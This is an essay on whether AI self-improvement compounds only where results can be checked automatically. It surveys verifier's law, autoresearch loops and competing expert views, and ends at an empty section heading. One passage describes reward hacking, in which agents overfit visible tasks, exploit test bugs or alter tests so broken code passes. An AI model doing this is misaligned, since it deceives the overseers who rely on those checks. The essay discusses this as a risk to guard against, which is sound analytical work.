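# Cheap verification as a condition for AI self-improvement

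## The self-improvement loop and the meaning of cheap verification

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. On one view, progress from this work compounds only where a machine can check the results, as in programming, mathematics and games, and will stall where judging their quality requires people. For example, a computer can check within seconds whether a program rewritten to run faster passes its tests and how fast it runs, but judging a proposed research direction may take years, and experts may still disagree about it then.

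The idea of self-improving machines is much older than the concern with checking. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines". Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), uses a more modest term, AI R&D automation, for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no human. According to the institute, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

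Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose or code. Developers improve them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

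### The loop, step by step

A self-improvement loop has four steps. Something proposes a change, a verifier checks it, a rule or a person decides whether to keep it, and the kept changes go into a successor that starts the next round. A verifier is anything that checks whether an output is good, such as a test suite, a proof checker, the rules of a game, another model, or a human reader.

*Veritas* (2026) documents in detail a small loop for improving Veritas, a system that writes automatic checkers for the tasks of AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools). In each round, a model or one of the researchers proposed a single edit. A mechanical screen rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, for instance by naming one. The edited system then ran on two sets of tasks, and the edit was kept only if agreement with the official labels rose on the validation set. Over 32 rounds,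 the loop kept four edits.

People can take part in any of the four steps. In the first, they choose the problem and may supply the idea. In the second, they may judge each result themselves or write a test beforehand that does the judging. In the third, a reviewer approves or rejects a change, and in the fourth, somebody decides to pay for training the successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three arrangements by who validates the improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring while people audit outcomes and control release. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with nobody reviewing them. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe the second arrangement.

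Verification has to be cheap because most proposed changes fail. Phil Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "autoresearch", a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error on held-out text falls. About 700 experiments yielded some 20 changes that carried over. Together, these cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take one machine about two and a half days. If each had needed a working day of an expert's attention, the same search would have taken that expert nearly three years.

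### Improving an output, a model and a process

"Self-improvement" can mean at least three things. The first is improving an output, as when an agent corrects a program until it passes its tests. The agent itself does not change. The second is a lasting change to the system, as when an agent adds a tool to its own software or a training run alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). The third is a change to the process that produces better systems, so that later improvements come faster or are larger.

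Suppose the first round of a loop brings a gain of *g*, and every later round brings *q* times the gain of the round before it. After *n* rounds the total gain is *g*(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹). If *q* is below 1, the gains saturate, and the total never passes *g*/(1 − *q*). For example, a first gain of 10 points with *q* = 0.8 leads to at most 50 points, however long the loop runs. If *q* is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount. If *q* is above 1, each round adds more than the last, which is what "compounding" means. There is no reason to expect *q* above 1 from a fixed process, since the source of the gains has not changed. Only improving the process itself can make gains compound without limit, and it may not do so.

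The second and third cases are hard to tell apart when the model being improved also proposes the improvements, because a better model may also be a better proposer. Developers seldom measure whether it is. Schmid cites an agent that worked for 17 hours, at a cost of about $50, on the software surrounding the language model Kimi K3 and raised its benchmark result from 69 to 79 tasks out of 89. That improvement lasts, but nobody showed that the improved system was any better at finding its next change. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, comes closer to the third case because it sped up by 23% a piece of code used in training Google's own Gemini models. But a faster component is a one-off gain unless it also helps the next improvement come sooner.

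### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Automatic loops are possible because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. The usual example is sudoku, where filling the grid takes many trials but checking a full one only means looking over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. John D. Cook gives two mathematical cases in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Internet security rests on problems, such as the one behind RSA encryption, whose solutions a computer can confirm in a split second but practically never find. Solving a differential equation may require an inspired guess, but anyone can check the guess by substituting it into the equation. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable where checking is much easier than generating, because the user can discard the failures.

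Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that following another person's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Sometimes checking is harder. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a moment to invent but years to test on a population. Many scientific hypotheses are also much quicker to propose than to test.

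A task's place on this scale is not fixed either, because somebody can do part of the checking in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem, and a test suite with ample coverage does the same for a program. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, puts the industry that does this preparation at $10 billion. Companies hire experts, such as a specialist in cross-border buyouts, to design a simulated office, a task and the criteria for success, and AI developers buy these environments by the thousand to train their models.

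A test suite can be used to check solutions to an open problem, provided that someone can write down what a correct solution must do before anyone has one. An answer key cannot be used this way. Yegon Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that a competition problem is easy to check only for someone who has the answer. Without the key, checking a proposed answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the answer alone reveals little and the checker has to rebuild the derivation. A key can therefore be used to train a model on problems that people have already solved, in the hope that the skill carries over to others.

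### Verifier's law and two further conditions

In July 2025, the AI researcher Wei generalized from these observations that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei called this "verifier's law" and broke verifiability down into five conditions. The two examples from the beginning differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

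| Condition | What it requires | A faster program | A research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Same results, less time | Experts disagree |
| Speed | A check takes a few seconds | Usually seconds | Often years |
| Scalability | Many checks can run at once | As many as there are machines | Each needs people and a budget |
| Low noise | The verdict follows quality closely | Repeated timings agree | Luck and the skill of the team weigh heavily |
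| Continuous reward | The score ranks many solutions | By running time | Roughly, and in hindsight |

Wei explains the law by how neural networks learn. Training makes many small adjustments to a network, and when the five conditions hold, a developer can make a lot of them, each based on a lot of information. The fifth condition is the easiest to meet, because although most benchmark questions have only right and wrong answers, averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

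As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This supports the law less than it appears to, because benchmarks that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular, as Wei also says. Popular benchmarks are therefore almost all checkable tasks, and they offer little comparison with tasks that are hard to check.

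The law is about training a system to do a task. A loop of many rounds, each building on the last, needs two more things from its verifier.

One requirement is resistance to gaming. A test that fairly measures one programmer's honest work may fail against a search through thousands of candidates, because the search will find the test's gaps. Exploiting such a gap without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Schmid writes that an agent usually does this by overfitting the tasks it can see, using a bug in the tests, or changing a test so that broken code passes. Schmid concludes that the agent and the evaluator must be kept separate, and the screen and separate validation tasks in *Veritas* are precautions of this kind. Wei's low-noise condition does not fully cover this risk, because random error tends to cancel over many trials, whereas a longer search benefits more from an exploitable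 flaw. Even a small rate of wrongly accepted changes can limit how much a loop improves.

The other is agreement between the score and what people want. The two can differ even when no one cheats. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Counting lines is instant and exact. Anthropic says that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have little motive to pad the count. Yet it calls the figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. A score may also match what people want at first and later stop doing so. Chen and colleagues describe loops that are honest and stable but keep optimizing an objective that is no longer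 worth pursuing. They argue that this failure is harder to detect than the others because detecting it requires a standpoint outside the loop's own criteria.

Cheap verification is checking that is automatic, fast, low in noise, hard to fool, and low in cost relative to producing the output. It comes in degrees. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent (2026)*, a guide to building such loops, ranks verifiers on five levels, with a deterministic check at the top, a human checkpoint at the bottom, and a model's opinion just above the human checkpoint. The guide warns against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic check.

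### Three versions of the claim

People who say that self-improvement depends on verification may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The first is that cheap verification is necessary for compounding. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, come close to this when they write that verification, "not capability, sets the frontier". They counted 55 closed loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them the check was an executable test or exact match, a simulation, or the reproduction of a reported result. The exceptions were one loop in robotic manipulation and a narrow one in law, and eight fields had no loop at all. Models already score well on examinations in several fields without easy checks, including history and economics, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the gap. But the census only records where researchers have built loops.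 It cannot show that a loop in history would fail if somebody paid for the judging, and Tan and colleagues' own explanation is that people build loops where building them is cheap. A better test of necessity would be a case where improvement compounded over a long time despite slow, expensive judgment, and human science is the obvious candidate.

The second version is that cheap verification is sufficient. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The word "solvable" makes this prediction hard to refute, because any problem AI fails to solve could turn out to have been unsolvable. Solving such problems also need not lead to self-improvement. A perfect packing of hexagons does nothing to improve the system that found it, and a self-improvement loop with a flawless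 verifier may still stop producing gains.

On the third version, AI research already has enough cheap verification. This claim concerns only one field, so a person can accept it and still believe that cheap verification is necessary everywhere. In support, Anthropic observes that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude already does such work well when the goal is fixed. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model while passing the same correctness checks, it achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world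 gains in training speed. For now, humans remain better at what the company calls research taste, which is choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic contends that acceleration still compounds even if Claude never acquires this taste, because each researcher directs far more work than before.

That last step is the doubtful one. If every researcher steers ten times as much work, research speeds up once, by some factor. The speedup compounds only if that factor keeps growing and the human part of the work doesn't hold it back. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, making human review a new bottleneck.

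## The view that self-improvement compounds only where checking is automatic

Some researchers expect human review to remain a bottleneck wherever no machine can take over the checking. They hold that cheap verification is necessary for compounding, and their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-improvement loop needs selection, because most proposed changes do not help.
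2. Selection needs a signal from outside the system that made the proposals.
3. Where no automatic check provides this signal, it has to come from human judgment or physical experiments, and neither works at machine speed.
4. So a loop outside the checkable fields either waits for its verdicts and runs at human speed, or goes on without them and drifts away from what people wanted.

### The need for an outside signal

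Hardly anyone disputes that a loop needs selection, given how few of the changes tried in Karpathy's loop were useful. More people dispute the need for an outside signal. Chen and colleagues call every improvement loop a "claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." They rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests and other checks that run the output, then models acting as judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. In the papers they surveyed, loops with more reliable signals improved more, although they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

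An experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) isolates the effect of outside information on a system's ability to recover a hidden rule. A system that trained only on evidence it had generated itself barely improved, and its accuracy against the outside world ended at about 54%. With random checks from outside, accuracy reached 99%, and the system recovered the exact rule in 87.5% of cases. How well a system agreed with its own evidence did not indicate whether it was improving. But the task was artificial, and the experimenters could consult the known answer at any time, so the experiment shows that outside information is valuable but does not test what happens when it is scarce.

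Chen and colleagues also describe the Mirror Loop study, in which language models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. The decline alone is weak evidence, since a good answer also needs fewer changes over time. The amount of change rose again after a single outside check in the third round, which is stronger evidence. Self-correction without outside help is still somewhat useful when a model only has to compare its answer with explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

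### Slow verdicts and drift

Suppose a team needs one week to devise a change and four weeks to find out whether it helped, so it can complete about ten rounds a year. An AI system that devised changes instantly would raise this to only thirteen. The team could test many changes at once, but rounds cannot overlap when each builds on the results of the last.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which programs propose updates and an automatic gate must accept or reject each one in finite time. If the programs are unrestricted and a proposal can refer to itself, no gate can accept every update that is an improvement and reject every one that isn't. The paper also shows that a measured score can rise in every round while the true score falls. These results apply to programs, the standard example of something easy to check, so self-improvement can drift in checkable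 fields too. The difference between those fields and others is a matter of degree. In practice, developers can reduce the risk by restricting which updates a system may propose and by occasionally bringing in an outside check.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on how often such checks are needed. According to Chen and colleagues, loops with no outside signal do degrade, but no practical system has to run that way, and nobody has established how little outside signal is enough. A loop that needs a human verdict on every change runs at human speed, but if one verdict per thousand changes is enough to prevent degradation, a small staff could supervise a fast loop in a field with no automatic checks. The Mirror Loop result poses a difficulty for the view because one check in ten rounds made a difference.

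The best statistical support comes from the census by Tan and colleagues, who sorted fields into five levels by how people check practical work. From easiest to hardest, the levels are executable tests, simulation, reproduction of a reported result, laboratory procedures and expert opinion. The harder the checking, the fewer closed loops a field had, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Fields where models were more capable also had more loops, but that link weakened and lost statistical significance when they controlled for the type of checking. The link with checking remained strong when they controlled for capability. This comparison covers only 17 fields, too few to separate the two explanations clearly. In August 2026 they more than doubled the census by adding 33 loops, none of them at the two hardest levels.

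### Hassabis on code, mathematics and laboratories

At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research speed up work on the next generation. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output is verifiable, according to a transcript published by the World Economic Forum. In natural science, researchers may have to run an experiment to learn whether a new compound or a prediction about physics is right, which takes longer. Robots and other hardware may also limit the speed of a loop that includes them.

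Hassabis mentioned another obstacle besides slow checking. He said AI systems could solve existing problems but could not yet come up with the right question or hypothesis, which he considered much harder. If he is right, even an instant test for every chemical compound would not be enough to automate chemistry.

Hassabis's position is milder than the full argument. He said he could "definitely" see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, but that fully closing the loop was possible but "an unknown". In some fields, he said, it might first require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans. AI research lies somewhere between his two examples. It is largely code, and its experiments run on computers, but training a large model can take months.

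*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom it names as Google DeepMind's chief, said in November that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This process has sped up with scientists involved, but whether it can work without them remains an open question.

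### Kapoor and Narayanan on narrow gains

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues apply the argument to AI research. They expect agents to make rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing AI systems faster and cheaper to run, a task for which companies already use agents productively. But they do not think rising scores on such tasks will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. In open-ended research, success is often unclear for some time, and researchers have to test promising hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches. Part of their evidence is a 2026 study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which human experts rejected both agent-written papers.

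Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues also expect obstacles that nobody has noticed because they are not yet slowing progress. Developers did not realize how much they would need high-quality training environments until these proved useful, and few people thought about how data centers would get power before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. If many such obstacles remain, making the work that AI can do a hundred times faster would speed up AI development overall only a little.

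This forecast is presented as a view, and it comes with two concessions: better training may overcome the agents' weaknesses, and self-improvement may not depend on open-ended research. The second matters more. People who think AI research is already checkable maintain that a long series of small, measurable improvements is enough. If they are right, agents could be poor at open-ended research without slowing self-improvement much. The argument from unnoticed obstacles is also hard to test, because any period of fast progress could come just before the next obstacle.

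### "The Goodhart Singularity" and the supply of problems

A verifier is useless without problems to work on, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that these problems come only from slow contact with the world. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superhuman ability in everything else would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated laboratory to keep raising its benchmark scores while real ability outside the laboratory lags behind.

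AI systems become good at what they practice, and Reed thinks AI companies lack the data for them to practice most tasks. Coding is an exception because programs are text and the internet is full of them. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. A language model can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion and still play it badly. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

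Reed then considers ways a laboratory might get around the shortage and concludes that progress is still "bottlenecked on signal". A model that learns more from each example gains nothing where there are no examples. Simulation fails because the AI researchers would have to recognize success at tasks they do not yet understand. Even in coding, Reed notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular benchmark. In a market, information about what people want does not exist until they respond to a real product. Another option is to build a system that learns very quickly after release, but Reed doubts that the laboratory could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

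This view depends on skills transferring poorly from one field to another. As evidence, Reed points to the uneven abilities of current models and to the way developers improve them. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure. That would be an odd way to work if models generalized well. However, it is evidence only about current methods. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

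The answer about fast learners is the least convincing. A laboratory could set aside games, programming languages and other tasks that a model has never seen, and measure how quickly it learns them. Success there would not guarantee success in business or politics, but it would help separate good learning methods from bad ones. The argument is also weak for AI research itself. As Reed acknowledges, a laboratory that uses its own coding tools is its own customer, so it has a steady supply of real problems. If Reed is right, AI may still become much better at building AI, but its abilities in other fields will depend on how fast companies can deploy it there.

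Narayanan takes a similar position in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. An agent that books travel, for example, will often have to learn about unusual cases inside real organizations. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the agent still makes mistakes.

### Predictions and possible refutations

If this view is right, AI should improve quickly at tasks that are scored automatically, these gains should spread little to other tasks, and people should keep choosing the problems. A fair test requires deciding in advance which tasks count as checkable. Otherwise, a defender of the view could explain any surprising success by claiming that the task must have had an automatic check after all. Tan and colleagues' five levels suit this test because they are based on how people check the work, not on how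 well AI does it.

Gains on scored tasks have been fast. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Tan and colleagues report that the best score rose from 38.8% to the low nineties in two years. The prediction would fail if AI made no progress for years on a task with a fast and accurate check, despite heavy investment and plenty of room for improvement. But that would only show that such a check is not sufficient for progress, and it could still be necessary.

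Spillover is harder to measure. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, each with one test of knowledge and one of practical work, and found scores 35 to 83 points lower on the practical test. This fits the prediction, but in five of the pairs the two scores may come from different systems, and a gap measured at one time does not show whether practical ability is catching up. A better test would be to train a model only on games, code and simulations. If experts judged that its open-ended work improved about as fast as its scores, the prediction would be wrong. Narayanan told Cotra that substantial transfer of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would count strongly against a speed limit. Cotra pointed out that outsiders do not know what AI companies train their models on, so they cannot easily tell transfer from direct training.

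Chen and colleagues divide problem choice into judging proposed research directions and coming up with them. Researchers can test how well AI judges directions. On SoundnessBench, a collection of 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers, twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals. Better verifiers do not help AI come up with directions, because a verifier checks answers to a question that has already been chosen.

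A laboratory could test the prediction that people will keep choosing the problems by dividing its computing budget at random between projects chosen by researchers and projects chosen by an AI system. If the AI's projects proved at least as valuable several years later, and other laboratories found the same, people would no longer be needed for this role. Cotra suggested a sign that might appear sooner: internal records showing that AI companies give their systems the authority of a team leader, including control over purchases and large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would substantially change his views. But such records alone would show only that companies trust AI with these decisions, which they might do before it makes them well.

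## The view that AI research can already be checked well enough

Many people who expect rapid self-improvement agree that it needs good checks, but they think AI research already has them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are worse than people at almost everything and excel only where there are many "verifiable proxies", meaning measurable scores that stand in for what people want. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but cannot edit Patel's videos.

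Patel groups AI research with mathematics as a field where results can be checked well enough. An AI system that was good only at AI research could find better ways to train models, and the resulting models would be better at everything else too. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6.

### Measurable proxies for general ability

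Patel's main proxy is a model's loss on held-out text, which is text that developers have kept out of its training data. A language model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

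Perplexity is *e*ᴸ, where *L* is the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss does well on Wei's five conditions. It is objective, quick to compute and fairly free of noise, and it shows even slight improvements. Karpathy's loop used loss to decide which changes to keep.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text, so developers should track improvements in prediction. But some large gains don't show up in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same after this initial training,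 called pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A loop that selected only for low loss would not have favored o3.

Patel therefore adds measures that do not depend on how a model was trained. One is how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, something people do much faster than current AI. Another is how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel also suggests asking whether a model trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

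Games and formal proofs are easy to check. The relativity test is much less practical because it requires training a separate model on a small stock of old texts, and somebody would have to judge how far an incomplete theory had got. The game test measures general learning ability only as long as developers do not train for it. A laboratory that trained its models on ten thousand games might get a model that learns the next game quickly but is no better at learning anything else.

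### Whether discoveries carry over

Patel expects gains on these proxies to carry over to other tasks because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to beat the best translation systems of 2017, and it also turned out to be very good at predicting text and generating images. Developers built the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, for high school mathematics and simple programming. People now use reasoning models in many fields.

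This is compatible with Reed's claim that skills transfer poorly. A transformer trained to translate cannot draw. People had to train the same design again on pictures, which were plentiful. An AI researcher could discover an excellent general method and still lack the data to apply it to business strategy. To get around the shortage Reed describes, it would need to discover methods that learn from far fewer examples. Patel's video game test is at least meant to measure that ability.

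The transformer and reasoning models are also two of the field's greatest successes, so we can't infer from them how often a method that raises one score helps on other tasks. People tend to forget the methods that raised only one score.

Even a general method may look useless in a small experiment. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In a hypothetical example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run that uses 100,000 times as much computation. Some methods do harm at small scale, so a loop that tested ideas only on small models would discard them. Davidson thinks this probably doesn't slow self-improvement significantly, but that judgment depends on a guess about how AI companies measure progress.

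### Ord and Patel on mathematics

AI's recent successes with open mathematical problems did much to change Patel's mind. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a more cautious lesson from such results. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and later much of the manipulation of formulas. Ord accepts that they are now taking over proof, but he considers proof less important than asking the right questions and opening new fields, as the inventors of probability theory did.

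Ord argues that there are too many possible questions for a machine to find the important ones by going through them all. More mathematical statements could fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the most interesting short ones before the stars burned out. An automatic judge of which questions are interesting would not solve this, because the machine would still have to generate each question before judging it. Good mathematicians somehow find important questions without going through the unimportant ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. There is no good benchmark for the skill, and so no good training data or verifiable reward for teaching it. Ord adds that AI may still acquire it, perhaps very soon.

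Patel answers that AI has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without this skill, and that AI research needs it less. Mathematicians care about most conjectures because a proof might lead to new concepts. AI laboratories, by contrast, want whatever makes training more efficient or models smarter, and "don't care about theory for its own sake". Working through a long list of well-defined problems would therefore be worth much more to them than to mathematicians.

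Ord was writing about mathematics, so Patel can accept all of Ord's points and still be right about AI research. Whether Ord's counting argument also applies to AI research is a harder question, since there are also far too many possible changes to a training program to try them all. But an experiment in AI research returns a score, and a change that lowers the loss slightly hints at where to look next, while a proof of a dull theorem gives no comparable hint about where the deep theorems are. This favors Patel, at least for improvements that a search can reach in steps that each improve the score.

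Patel suggests that even the transformer was closer to this kind of improvement than it seems. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already recognized the value of attention, its central mechanism. Attention lets a network pass information between distant parts of a text. A persistent system that was good at connecting ideas might have found the right combination. This is plausible, but the combination is much easier to see in hindsight, and a researcher in 2015 had many other ideas to combine.

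The mathematical problems that AI has solved were also ones that people had already stated precisely and identified as important, sometimes over decades. AI laboratories have a clear overall goal, smarter models, but someone still has to turn that goal into problems whose solutions can be scored.

### Wu's objection about defining the metric

Cindy Wu made this last point in a post on X, which Patel quotes and answers. Wu writes that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that a definition that is hard to game depends on data and training environments. Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into something a system can safely optimize, and that Patel avoids this problem by saying that AI will automate the data.

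Patel first replies that good metrics exist, and lists the proxies. Patel argues that because intelligence is general, a real breakthrough shows up on many measures at once. This partly addresses gaming, since a change that exploits a flaw in one test is unlikely to also raise the scores on ten unrelated tests. However, the protection works only while there are some tests that the system is not optimized for. If it is optimized for all ten, it may find flaws in each of them. The laboratory then has to make new tests, which is the work Wu is talking about.

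Patel's argument about data relies on an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. According to Patel, the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. These were machine learning researchers, not experts in what the texts were about. An AI system could also do this work by training models on differently filtered text and comparing the results.

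The experiment also exposes a weakness in Patel's favorite proxy, loss on a fixed text. Patel and Han could not use it to rank their models because the models had learned from different data, and a collection that happened to resemble the test text would have had an advantage. They instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and accepted noisier results. The cleanest measure was therefore unsuitable for the kind of work that brought the largest gains, and people had to choose another.

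The experiment provides little evidence about Wu's training environments because it covers only pretraining. A developer who wants to train a model to give legal advice by reinforcement learning has to define good legal advice, which isn't necessary for filtering web pages, and companies currently hire experts to do this. Wu's objection therefore stands for skills that developers teach after pretraining, unless models can learn to write reliable environments themselves. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

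### Progress by scaling and fixing

If most AI research consisted of repairs, as Anthropic contends, it would need fewer new metrics. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, had already made the case at more length in *Automating AI Research* (2026). Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. When researchers enlarge a system and repair what breaks, they can test a repair by checking whether it fixes the failure. If a training run crashes at a certain size, for example, a successful repair stops the crash without making the model worse.

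*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a good example. In principle, the original transformer could take in text of any length, but long texts needed so much memory that the computer's processors sat almost idle. In 2019, a new version of attention made longer texts practical but somewhat reduced the model's quality. Later versions recovered most of that quality and still used little memory. Researchers could measure both memory use and quality at every stage. Patel and Han likewise think that much research on model design has consisted of removing obstacles to larger training runs, a benefit that their factor of 3.7 does not capture.

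Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but bets that it can improve itself without them, though more slowly. Clark sees an over 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

Small steps may not be enough, even though most steps are small. The repairs to attention were possible only because somebody had invented the transformer. If each design allows a limited number of worthwhile repairs, the gains from them will shrink, like the series with *q* below 1, until a new design starts another series. An AI system that could only make repairs would then run out of them sooner and have to wait for a person to invent the next design. In a similar scenario, which Anthropic describes but considers unlikely, more data and computation might not produce the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress might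 need a replacement for the transformer.

Anthropic has some evidence that models are acquiring a more modest kind of judgment. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest the next step without seeing what happened later. Another Claude model, which could see the outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing moments when the researcher went wrong favored the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test also relied on a model's ratings instead of running the suggested experiments, so it is less reliable than the checks Patel has in mind.

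### Evidence that would settle the matter

If Patel is right, AI systems that optimize measurable proxies should discover training methods that also improve abilities nobody was measuring. Faster progress on a proxy does not by itself show that this is happening. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is narrow, and the figures do not show why the decline sped up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the timing, though gw does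 not claim to know that it is true.

A laboratory could run a more direct test by having AI agents develop a training method using a fixed set of proxies. Outside evaluators would then train large models with this method and with the best human one, on equal budgets, and compare the models on tasks the agents had never seen, including open-ended work graded by experts. Patel's view would gain strong support if the agents' method also won on these tasks, especially if the resulting models found the next improvement faster. If agents kept winning on the proxies for several generations but lost their advantage on the unseen tasks, that would show that AI research lacks the checks it needs. If they repeatedly failed even on the proxies, that would point to a different problem, since good checks may not be enough for self-improvement.

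Public evidence could also show that the proxies do not track general ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Patel's standard is how fast a model learns a new game, so beating one after long training would not meet it. But if models learned unfamiliar games as quickly as people do, and years later still could not learn an ordinary office job, the game test would have failed as a measure of general ability.

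## How a verifier's errors limit what a loop can gain

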